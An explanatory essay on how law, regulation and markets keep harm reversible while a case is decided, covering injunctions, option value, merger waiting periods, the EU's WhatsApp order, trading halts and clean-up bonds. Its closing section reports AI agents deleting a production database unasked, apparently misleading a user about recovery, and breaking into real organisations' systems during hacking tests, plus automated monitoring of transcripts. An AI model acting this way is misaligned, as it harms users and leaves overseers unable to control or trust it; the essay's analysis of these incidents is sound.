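Some courts don't allow such trade-offs. *A Need for Clarity* (Vaughn, 1990) describes a traditional test that requires the plaintiff to prove each factor separately, including a strong likelihood of winning. With a 40% chance of winning, the woman would fail this test and lose the house. Vaughn prefers balancing the factors. That is the better approach to irreversible harm, because a fixed threshold stays the same however bad a mistake would be.

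### Using orders to correct incentives

*Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine* (Brooks and Schwartz, 2005) focuses more on how people behave before the judgment. Someone whose right to act is uncertain has too little incentive to avoid harm, like the contractor who paid for only one flood in four.

*Interlocutory Remedies* (Richard Brooks, 2016) gives the example of a buyer who has paid in advance for goods that are worth 100 to her and would cost the seller 70 to supply. If the seller is sure to owe damages of 100 for breaking the contract, he supplies the goods. If there is only a 50% chance that a court will make him pay, he expects to pay 50, which is less than the 70 he saves by not supplying the goods, so he breaks the contract.

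An injunction can correct this by giving the decision to the buyer. She can have the court order the seller to perform, but she must repay his costs if he wins at trial. Without the order, she expects 50 in damages. With it, she gets goods worth 100 and has a 50% chance of owing his costs of 70, which leaves her with 65 on average, so she asks for the order. If the goods cost 130 to supply, the order would leave her with only 35 on average, and she would not ask for it. At any chance of winning below 100%, she gains from the order only if the goods are worth more to her than they cost to supply.

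The judge doesn't need to predict who will win or to decide whether money would be an adequate remedy. But the method depends on a plaintiff who bears the whole harm, knows about it and can afford to repay the other side. The buyer meets these conditions, but the passengers on Flight 302 didn't know how dangerous the aircraft was and couldn't have covered the cost of grounding it.

### Eric Brooks's case against weighing harms

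Eric Brooks argued in 2023 that judges usually shouldn't weigh harms at this stage. He began with a January 2022 US Supreme Court decision that suspended a federal workplace rule requiring COVID-19 vaccination or testing. States and employers said the rule would cost billions of dollars, and the government said it would save more than 6,500 lives. The justices answered that "it is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs".

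Brooks observes that judges are often unsure of the law even after a full trial, but act on their best guess. They don't award a disputed field to whichever claimant cares about it more. A judge who awards the field on that basis for the two years before the trial has temporarily replaced property law with a personal view of what would be best.

Brooks also thinks Posner's formula counts harm twice. Lawmakers already weighed the harms when they decided what to forbid, so the chance of winning reflects that judgement. He compares multiplying that chance by the harm to diagnosing obesity by multiplying a man's waist size by his body mass index.

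For Brooks, the early stage differs from the final one because the court will get to reconsider. It should therefore consider how much of each choice's effect will become permanent before then. If p is the chance that the court will finally choose A, it should choose A for now if

p × (share of B's effects that become permanent) > (1 − p) × (share of A's effects that become permanent)

He applies this to a prisoner who asks a judge to postpone his execution for a year while he develops a new constitutional argument. The judge thinks the argument has a 40% chance of succeeding. Perhaps 5% of the effects of postponement are permanent, such as a year's prison costs, while all of the effects of execution are permanent. That gives 0.40 for postponing and 0.03 against, so she should postpone.

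If both choices are equally easy to reverse, the shares cancel out and the judge should decide who is probably right. One of Brooks's examples is a lawsuit over Yogi, a 575-pound bear whose owner kept him in a residential neighbourhood. The Illinois judges considered whether living in a cage was contrary to the nature of bears, but they did not need to, because Yogi could move out and later return, or stay and later move out.

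This test works less well when both choices cause irreversible harm but one harm is much worse. Suppose a farmer wants to fell a 300-year-old oak on disputed land today so that his harvester can reach a field of wheat before a storm ruins it. If the judge thinks the farmer is slightly more likely than not to own the land, Brooks's test lets him fell the tree. The test treats both mistakes as equally bad, roughly as ordinary civil trials do. Criminal law, by contrast, treats convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one.

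Brooks's argument is mainly about what judges are entitled to decide. It gives judges good reason to hesitate before overriding the law on policy grounds, but it gives medicines and aviation regulators little reason to hesitate, because their job usually includes weighing harms.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher and, separately, the economist Claude Henry worked out how the chance to learn affects an irreversible decision. Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide. Society would gain £30 million from the first year of sales. Tests will then show whether the pesticide is safe or harms groundwater. Society would gain another £100 million if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.7, and lose £200 million if it is harmful, which has a probability of 0.3.

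| Choice | Calculation (£ million) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, with no way to undo it | 30 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 40 |
| Wait a year, then launch only if it is safe | 0.7 × 100 | 70 |
| Launch now and withdraw it in time if it is harmful | 30 + 0.7 × 100 | 100 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then launch | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |

An official who asked only whether the benefits of launching the pesticide immediately exceed the costs would approve it, because the expected net gain is £40 million. Waiting a year is worth £30 million more, because it gives up £30 million but avoids a 30% chance of losing £200 million, an expected loss of £60 million. If the company can withdraw the pesticide before the loss happens, launching now is best, since it avoids the loss and keeps the first year's gain.

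Waiting is worth only £10 million if nobody learns anything in the meantime, so the tests add £60 million to its value. Economists call this increase quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes it from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The latter is only £30 million here, because without the tests the official would have launched at once, with an expected value of £40 million.

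The £100 million figure also depends on withdrawal always coming in time. If it came too late 27.5% of the time, as correction did in the bank example, launching now would be worth £83.5 million. That is still better than waiting, but waiting would be better if withdrawal came too late more than half the time.

### When learning does not favour waiting

Delaying a decision may not produce any new information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone went ahead. If the harm to groundwater shows up only after farmers have used the pesticide, the official learns nothing about it by waiting a year. Launching, worth £40 million, is then better than waiting, worth £10 million, even though the launch is irreversible.

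A small trial may be better than either. If a tenth of farmers try the pesticide for a year, and both the early gain and the possible loss are a tenth as large, the expected value is 3 + 70 − 6, or £67 million. But a trial gives little protection against harm that spreads by itself. If use on a few farms could cause the whole £200 million loss, the trial's expected value would fall to only £13 million.

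Information can also be too unreliable or too expensive to wait for. If the tests missed half of all harmful pesticides, waiting would be worth £40 million, the same as launching now. If the first year's gain were more than £60 million, even perfect tests would not justify the delay.

Bray makes a similar point about courts. When someone challenges a new regulation, experts for each side predict what it will do, but the judge would learn more by seeing it in operation. He suggests the judge might protect only the plaintiff and let the regulation apply to everyone else. This would serve as a kind of test, which is reasonable if the harm to everyone else would be reversible.

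### Precaution can be irreversible too

Suppose a new medicine would save 1,000 lives in the coming year if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it isn't, in which case it would kill 3,000 people before anyone could withdraw it. Another year of trials would settle the question. On average, approving it now would cause 300 deaths, while waiting would result in 900 deaths that the medicine could have prevented. Neither loss is reversible, and waiting is the better choice only if the chance that the medicine is unsafe is above 25%. Officials may still be tempted to wait, because families will know who died from the medicine but often can't tell who would have lived if it had come sooner.

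According to the precautionary principle, people shouldn't need full scientific certainty before guarding against a serious danger. Its strongest form forbids people from doing anything risky until they have shown it to be safe. Sunstein objects that this version gives no guidance when precaution is also risky. Approving a new medicine might kill people, but so might delaying it, so the principle would forbid both. Money spent on precautions can also be hard to recover, as when a firm buys specialised equipment only to meet a safety rule.

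Sunstein therefore proposes a narrower principle for irreversible harm, under which people should be willing to pay a premium to keep things as they are and preserve their options while they gather information. For the pesticide, the premium is the £30 million gain that society gives up by waiting, and it would be worth paying up to £60 million. For the medicine, waiting would lead to 900 expected deaths to avoid 300, which is too many.

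Supporters of stronger precaution reply that the risks on the two sides are often very unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of saving energy to reduce the need for offshore oil drilling. It argues that drilling risks a catastrophe, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. This is a good answer to anyone who merely points out that precaution has downsides. It is a weaker objection to Sunstein's principle, because people can find out that the risks are unequal only by comparing them.

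The centre's other, stronger reply is that weighing costs and benefits assumes science can supply all the necessary data. Analysts who can't estimate a harm may leave it out, which amounts to treating it as zero. If they left out the possible damage to groundwater, launching the pesticide would seem to be worth £130 million.

A break-even calculation solves part of this problem. If the launch is irreversible, waiting for the tests is better whenever the chance of harm is above 15%. An official who can't tell whether it is 20% or 50% can still decide to wait. If the estimates range from 1% to 50%, though, the calculation doesn't give an answer, and someone has to judge which mistake would be worse. Sunstein's principle doesn't give one either, because two people can accept it and still disagree about how much to give up to avoid irreversible harm.

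### A procedure for weighing both sides

Suppose it is December 2018, and an aviation official is deciding whether to ground the 737 MAX for three months while Boeing works on its fix. The official could proceed as follows:

1. Describe both mistakes. If the aircraft keep flying, there may be another crash, with about 170 deaths. If the official grounds them and no crash was coming, airlines and passengers lose three months of flights for nothing.

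2. Separate what people can restore or replace from what they can't. Boeing could pay the airlines for their idle aircraft, but nobody could restore the lives lost in a crash. The airlines' losses still count, because compensation would only pass the cost to Boeing.

3. Find the break-even point for a range of estimates. At an average of one crash every three years, the chance of one in three months is about 8%, or 14 expected deaths. At $14.2 million per statistical life, grounding the aircraft is worth about $200 million. If crashes average one a year, it is worth about $540 million. The higher rate deserves serious attention, since the first crash came less than two years after the aircraft entered service. Both sums are probably too low, since the value of a statistical life is only a price for small risks.

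4. Ask what anyone will learn during the delay, and whether it could change the decision. Investigators can study the first crash and Boeing can test its software while the fleet is on the ground. Keeping the aircraft in service might teach them little more unless another one crashed.

5. Look for the smallest measure that prevents the irreversible loss, and decide when to review it. Bray recommends that judges put time limits on more of their preliminary orders and ask both sides to name events that should end or extend them. The official could likewise ground the fleet for 30 days at a time, and lift the order early if Boeing showed that a single faulty sensor could no longer push the nose down.

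## Measures that hold harm back while a case is decided

Grounding a fleet of aircraft gives investigators time without risking deaths in a crash. Lawmakers and regulators have several other ways to keep harm reversible until a case is decided, and each changes the timing differently.

| Measure | Effect on the timing |
|---|---|
| Advance notice and waiting | Officials investigate before the harm can start |
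| Interim order | A quick provisional decision stops the harm during the full case |
| Pausing and cancelling trades | The harm stops automatically and stays reversible for longer |
| Emergency stop | An official acts without waiting for a court |
| Money set aside | Repairs can begin even if the wrongdoer is bankrupt |

### Making mergers wait

Before 1976, American companies could merge first and argue about it afterwards, as El Paso did for 17 years. Baer cites a study of 167 mergers that the government challenged between 1956 and 1971. The government asked for a preliminary injunction in only 50 of them, which suggests that officials often heard of a merger too late. Some companies hurried through "midnight mergers", and the lawsuits that followed took five to six years on average. The FTC had introduced its own reporting programme in 1969, but it couldn't make companies wait, so they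 could close the deal while officials were still gathering documents.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires both companies in a large merger to notify the FTC and the Justice Department, and usually to wait 30 days before combining. If officials want to know more, they issue a "second request" for internal documents, sales figures and testimony. The companies must then substantially comply, and usually wait another 30 days after that, before they can combine. Officials who still object must ask a court to block the merger.

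This reverses the incentive El Paso had, because a company that stalls now only postpones its own deal. Baer's example is Questar, which had the only pipeline supplying natural gas to Salt Lake City and wanted to buy half of Kern River, its one potential rival. Investigators found that Questar had already cut prices for some large customers to keep them from switching. The companies dropped the deal when the FTC prepared to go to court, and the whole matter took months. Baer ran the bureau that enforced the Act, so he had reason to pick a flattering case, but the Questar case closely resembles El Paso's.

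Most companies that have to wait before merging have done nothing wrong. According to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), companies reported 1,637 mergers in 2020 and the antitrust agencies investigated 169. Suppose a month's delay costs merging companies $1 million on average, and that without the delay, one in 50 merged companies would overcharge customers by $10 million a year for 17 years. Delaying 50 mergers would then cost $50 million and prevent $170 million in overcharges. If only one in 200 were harmful, preventing the same $170 million in overcharges would cost $200 million.

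That is a reason to exempt small mergers, which usually do less harm. In 2001 Congress raised the reporting threshold from no more than $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares the newly exempt mergers with others before and after the change. But investigations of the exempt mergers fell almost to zero, although harmful ones were still illegal, and the number of exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

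Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that more mergers need not mean less competition. That was a fair criticism of the 2019 evidence, since two small competitors may merge to become more efficient. Wollmann then studied American dialysis clinics in *How to Get Away with Merger*. Patients with failing kidneys visit these clinics several times a week and can't easily travel far. He found that exempt mergers almost completely avoided enforcement, left patients with fewer competing providers and worsened care, as measured by hospital admissions and deaths. This answers Stapp's objection for one industry, where selling the clinics later is a particularly bad remedy to rely on.

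The threshold, now about $134 million, is probably too blunt. *Stealth Mergers* reports that in 2020 the agencies investigated about 8.4% of mergers up to $50 million above it. More than a few of those just below it probably deserved a look too.

Advance notice of a merger also fails if officials don't recognise the danger. The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp beforehand and let both go ahead. A company can also capture a market without buying another company, and Google's payments to be the default search engine did not have to go through merger review.

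### The WhatsApp order

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can order a company to stop a practice while it investigates. In 2026 it used this power against Meta, which owns WhatsApp and has its own AI assistant. Rival assistants such as ChatGPT had chatted with people inside WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which businesses use to connect their systems to the app.

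- 15 October 2025: Meta announced new terms banning rival general-purpose assistants from the interface.
- 4 December 2025: The Commission opened an investigation.
- 15 January 2026: The ban took effect, which left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.
- 9 February 2026: The Commission told Meta that it might impose interim measures.
- 4 March 2026: Meta let rivals back in for a fee.
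- 15 April 2026: The Commission objected that the fee amounted to another ban.
- 5 May 2026: Meta put its case at a hearing.
- 9 June 2026: The Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October.

The order came 237 days after Meta announced the ban and 145 days after the ban took effect. That is slow for an emergency, though faster than the Commission usually acts. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a study, commissioned by the Commission's own competition department, which found that its investigations into possible infringements last almost four years on average. The Google Shopping case took seven years to reach a decision and another seven to get through the courts.

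The European Commission can act before a case is decided because it has less to prove at that stage. According to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the company must appear "at first sight" to have broken competition law, and there must be an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, not just to one competitor. The measures must also be proportionate, so the Commission has to weigh the burden they place on the company.

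On the first point, the Commission found that WhatsApp had apparently dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and that Meta was abusing this position. The Commission's case was stronger because Meta had originally given rivals access to WhatsApp. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that a dominant company generally has to share something it has never shared only if rivals can't compete without it. It is easier to establish a violation when a company withdraws access it once gave.

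The argument for urgency was that the market is new. People are still choosing their first AI assistant, and an early lead in users could become as hard to challenge as Google's in search. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the competition commissioner, Ribera (2026), warned that without the order "the market could have tipped" by the end of the investigation. She pointed out that the order only required Meta to return to what it had been doing until January.

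Meta disputed nearly all of this. ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reported that Meta denied the interface was a key way for chatbots to reach people and complained that the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. Meta argued that the European businesses that do pay would be subsidising OpenAI. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reported that in May Meta had offered rivals one free month.

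The Commission published its full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments that the Commission rejected: that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that paying the new fees gave them meaningful access.

Meta's best argument is that rivals didn't need WhatsApp. OpenAI said that 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, but many of them could presumably download the ChatGPT app instead. A little-known start-up may have no other way to find its first customers as cheaply. So the risk of irreversible harm seems greater for small assistants than for ChatGPT. An order giving free access only to small companies might have answered much of Meta's complaint about subsidies, but it would also have left out some of the rivals best able to challenge Meta.

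Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention neither a ruling nor a suspension of the order. If the order stands, it lasts until the Commission decides the main case or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

The Meta order is only the second of its kind under Regulation 1/2003, the law that has governed these cases since 2004. The first, in October 2019, concerned Broadcom, which makes chips for television boxes and modems. Broadcom's contracts pushed manufacturers to buy all or nearly all of certain chips from it. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40608* (2020), customers hold tenders only every 18 to 24 months, so a rival that missed one could be shut out for a long time. The Commission issued the order less than four months after opening the case. Broadcom went to court but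 then offered binding commitments, and the case ended within a year of the order.

In an earlier case, in 2001, the Commission ordered IMS Health, a data company, to let competitors in Germany use its copyrighted system for collecting data. A court suspended the order within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and didn't think the harm was irreparable. The Commission gave up in 2003 after a German court ruled for IMS Health (Hogan Lovells, 2019).

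If the suspicion against Meta also proves wrong, Meta will have served its competitors for free for up to three years. Those rivals don't have to post a bond, unlike the surgical distributor in *American Hospital Supply*. Meta could sue the Commission, but EU courts award damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law. Still, Meta's losses would be mostly financial, and they could be roughly calculated.

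The order can't undo what happened between January and June. OpenAI and Microsoft had announced that they would leave WhatsApp, and some of their users will have got used to something else. It's also unclear whether Meta reopened the interface on time, since Steptoe found no public confirmation after the deadline. The order covers only the interface. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes how Meta placed its own assistant at various points within the app, and the order doesn't give rivals the same placement.

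The Commission could have acted before anyone lost access, because Meta had given three months' notice. Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil secured exemptions for users in their countries. Kirkwood reports that national authorities in the EU face a lower legal threshold, and that some practitioners find the Commission's standard too burdensome. The IMS Health case is a reason to be cautious about lowering that standard. But a quick order requiring a company to carry on as before is much easier to justify than one requiring it to share something for the first time.

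### Pausing and cancelling trades

Some markets move too fast for any court to act in time. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% or 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 1,000 points.

The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced much of the fall to one investment firm's automated sale of about $4.1 billion in futures contracts that track the value of 500 large companies. The firm had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster.

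At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Nobody had to establish before the pause who had caused the fall, or even that anyone had done wrong.

Individual shares went on trading at absurd prices for longer, some for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

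They could do this because a trade was not final when the computers matched it. Shares and money changed hands three days later, so cancelling a trade before then mostly meant deleting a record. American share trades have settled after one day since May 2024. That lowers the risk that a buyer or seller goes bankrupt before the trade is completed, but also leaves less time to cancel mistaken trades before shares and money change hands.

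Cancelling trades can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a share was worth $40 at 2:40. A trader buys it for $15 during the crash and sells it for $30 a minute later. The exchange cancels the purchase because $15 is more than 60% below $40, but the sale stands. The trader now owes someone a share and has to buy one for $40, which turns a $15 profit into a $10 loss. Someone who panicked and sold for $15 gets the share back, but someone who sold for $17 does not. Traders who expect this may refuse to buy in the next crash, when the market needs buyers.

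The rules that followed made cancellations more predictable and were meant to make them rarer. In June 2010 exchanges began to pause trading for five minutes in any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes. New rules in September fixed in advance how far from the normal price a trade had to be before an exchange would cancel it. From 2013 a system called limit up-limit down prevented most extreme trades. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses for five minutes if it is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also tightened the market-wide pauses, which the flash crash hadn't triggered because they required a 10% fall in the Dow. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

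A badly designed pause can do more harm than no pause. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide trading halts, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close together that, once prices neared the first, investors had reason to sell before the second stopped them from trading. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities dropped the system that night.

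A pause also does little if the bad news is real. American markets hit the 7% limit four times in March 2020, and shares kept falling until later that month because the pandemic had made many companies worth less. Pauses suit falls caused by a fault or by buyers briefly stepping back. They also miss losses made up of many small errors. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, bought and sold shares in 154 companies for 45 minutes and lost the firm about $460 million. Most of the prices had moved too little to meet the new test, so the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the shares.

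### Stops without a court

Physical dangers seldom come with a built-in delay, so lawmakers let some officials stop an activity at once and hear the arguments afterwards. Lawmakers grant this power inconsistently. An American mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order everyone out of that part of the mine, but an inspector at most other American workplaces has to rely on the employer's cooperation or on government lawyers getting a federal court order.

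British workplace inspectors can issue a prohibition notice that takes effect immediately. The employer can appeal, but the notice stays in force unless the tribunal decides otherwise. Keeping the notice in force during an appeal is valuable because suspended orders caused most of the late corrections in the bank example.

The FAA can ground an aircraft type by its own order, as it eventually did with the 737 MAX. It acted much faster after a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off on 5 January 2024. Nobody died. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel, and it let them return, once inspected, from 24 January. Boeing paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million for its initial losses, so money could largely make good the airline's loss.

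For household products, American officials mostly depend on persuasion. The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally cannot recall a product without the company's agreement, a formal hearing or a court order. On 17 April 2021 it warned families with small children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, which had killed a child who was pulled beneath it. Peloton called the warning misleading and did not agree to a recall until 18 days later.

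Pesticides are an easier case legally, since the EPA can issue a stop-sale order itself and, in an emergency, suspend a product before any hearing. In August 2024 it used this emergency power for the first time in almost 40 years, to suspend the weedkiller Dacthal. Exposure during pregnancy could disturb the fetus's thyroid hormones and lower the child's IQ, possibly for life. Yet the EPA had asked the manufacturer for the relevant studies in 2013 and received the crucial one only in 2022. An emergency power reduces the time it takes to decide on a suspension and carry it out, but it didn't shorten the nine-year wait for evidence. The suspension also can't reverse any harm to children exposed during those years.

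Stopping the wrong thing can be expensive as well as useless. In May 2011, officials in Hamburg blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly outbreak of E. coli. Within days, tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain, and investigators later traced the outbreak to sprouted fenugreek seeds. Meanwhile, shops across Europe had stopped buying Spanish vegetables, and the EU put up €210 million to compensate growers. The outbreak killed over 50 people, and the warning about cucumbers did not alert anyone to the sprouts. Even so, waiting for certainty would have been hard to defend while hospitals were filling up, and money could mostly make up for the growers' losses.

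Power of this sort is dangerous where the activity is political. A government that could close a newspaper as quickly as a mine could use that power to entrench itself, and a paper that reopened after an election would be too late to inform voters. A short expiry date limits this danger. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally lapses after 14 days and can be extended only once, for the same length, unless the other side agrees to more. An agency's emergency stop could work the same way, so that officials would have to justify keeping it in place.

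### Money set aside for the clean-up

Some businesses cause harm that is expected from the start. A mine leaves a pit and a nuclear plant leaves radioactive buildings, and the owner may have no money by the time they need cleaning up. Regulators therefore often require a bond before work starts. The company deposits money or pays another firm to guarantee the sum, and gets its deposit back if it cleans up properly. This removes part of the judgment-proof problem, because the money is available even if the company no longer exists.

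The cost to an honest company is fairly small. If a guarantor charges 2% a year, a $10 million bond costs $200,000 a year. But a guarantor may refuse a small company or demand most of the bond's value as security, which can keep out firms that would have cleaned up properly.

The larger problem is that the bonds are often too small. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992 and left behind water contaminated with acid, metals and cyanide. The state held a bond of a few million dollars, but the clean-up has cost more than $150 million.

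Summitville was an extreme case. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 1,463 mining operations on federal land had set aside about $982 million for clean-up, and that 52 of them were short by a total of about $61 million. The shortfall was only around 6% of the total needed, but the money for one mine can't be spent on another. The figure is also only accurate if the estimates of clean-up costs are right, and at Summitville they were badly wrong.

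Funds for decommissioning nuclear reactors have a similar weakness. American regulators use a formula to set the minimum fund for each reactor. In 2012 the same auditors compared these minimums with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors, and for five of them the minimum covered only 57% to 76% of the expected cost. In Britain the estimated cost of decommissioning seven gas-cooled power stations nearly doubled in real terms between 2005 and 2021, to £23.5 billion, and the government put £10.7 billion into the fund meant to cover it. This shortfall was at least discovered while the stations were still standing and the state could pay.

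A bond doesn't slow the harm. It can pay to fill a pit and plant grass, but if poisoned water kills the last population of a fish, money can't bring it back. Bonds also work poorly for damage that never stops. Suppose a closed mine needs $2 million of water treatment every year, forever. A fund that earns 4% a year after inflation needs $50 million to pay for that, while one that earns 2% needs $100 million. If the regulator assumes 4% and collects $50 million, but the fund earns only 2%, the money runs out after about 35 years, probably long after the company has gone.

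## How fast AI-run organisations can cause lasting harm

A closed mine can leak for decades, which gives a regulator time to notice that its fund is too small. The managers of the trading firm Knight Capital had only 45 minutes to react when its automated trading went wrong on the morning of 1 August 2012. Knight's software did not use AI, but this is the best-documented case of an automated firm acting faster than its managers could.

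### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new trading code to only seven of the firm's eight servers in late July 2012, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program split large orders into small ones and was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares, but engineers had moved its share counter in 2005 without retesting the program.

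When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders set off the old program, and it didn't stop. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

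The firm had several warnings:

- In October 2011, test data left running in another system had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.
- From 8:01 on the morning itself, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that named the fault. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but passing it didn't stop the trading. At the average pace of that morning, the account would have passed its limit within a second.

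The problem was detected quickly once trading began, and engineers spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. They guessed wrong at least once, when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked and set off the old program on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

The loss was hard to undo because someone had taken the other side of every trade in good faith. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the shares, so Knight had to unwind the rest at whatever price the market offered. In 37 of the shares, Knight made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors who traded them that morning paid too much or too little. Compensating those who lost money would have required working out what each share would have cost without Knight's orders.

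Finextra reported that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and the firm merged with a competitor, Getco, the following July. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) dates the penalty to October 2013, 441 days after the fault. The fine may have made other firms more careful, but it came far too late to stop the trading. The lasting harm fell mainly on Knight's owners, and much of the money they lost went to other traders.

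### How far AI runs organisations now

Very few organisations are fully run by AI yet. A shop in San Francisco opened by Andon Labs, a company that tests autonomous organisations, comes close. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna complete control over hiring, stock and design. Andon Labs described the shop as purely an experiment. In an earlier trial in spring 2025, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic had one of Anthropic's Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and lost money.

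Much more often, agents do part of the work in a company that people still run. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that many customers of Railway, the hosting company he works for, now use it through an agent. Agents can work for a long time without anyone checking each step. In four security tests that Anthropic examined in September 2026, single agents worked for 10 to 34 hours without a person taking a turn.

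Some of the oversight is automated too. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of what its models did. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A hundred people working full-time would have needed almost four years to review that many at five minutes each.

The incidents below therefore come from companies that people run. They are evidence of how quickly agents can do damage and how long people take to notice it. Any account of how a company would behave if agents also set its strategy is still a projection.

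### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, was using Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Claude. He gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

- Friday 24 April 2026: During a routine task in a test version of the software, the agent had trouble with a login. It deleted a storage volume to fix the problem, although nobody had asked it to. This removed the live database and the backups stored with it, in nine seconds.
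- Ten minutes later: Crane had already alerted Railway, which hosted the data.
- Saturday 25 April: Drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.
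- Sunday 26 April: Railway's chief executive spoke to Crane and restored the data within 30 minutes.

Detecting the deletion and tracing its source took ten minutes, and the repair took half an hour. Nearly all of the two days in between was spent waiting for someone who could find the right backup and was willing to use it. Railway kept disaster backups at another site, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made them look unavailable on screen.

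Railway's own staff had treated such deletions as final. When another customer lost data on 13 April, an employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the command deletes data immediately and permanently. Agents can be wrong about this too. In July 2025 a Replit agent deleted a live database, and Fortune (2025) reported that it appeared to mislead the user about whether the data could be recovered. A victim who believes such an answer may give up while recovery is still possible.

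According to Railway, PocketOS got all its data back. Nobody could undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday, though money could make up for most of what they lost.

### Intrusions that took months to find

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack by having them attack simulated computer networks. In some of these tests in early 2026, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September follow-up.

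- January 2026: A model broke into outside systems. Nobody at Anthropic noticed until August.
- April: The earliest of three further incidents took place.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, which prompted Anthropic to check its records.
- 23 July: Anthropic began its review, found signs of trouble and stopped all its hacking tests the same day.
- 24 July: It had identified three incidents.
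- 27 July: It notified the three organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.
- August: It found the January incident, which its first search had missed.

The earliest of the three incidents went undetected for about three months, and the one in January for at least six. Anthropic stopped the tests quickly after detection but took longer to understand the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By 9 September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and too ready to interpret signs of the real internet as part of a simulation.

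The worst of the July cases affected a company that happened to have the same name as the made-up target. Anthropic first reported that the model had obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If Anthropic erases its copies and nobody else has the data, the affected company regains control over it, like the patient whose medical records went to one wrong address.

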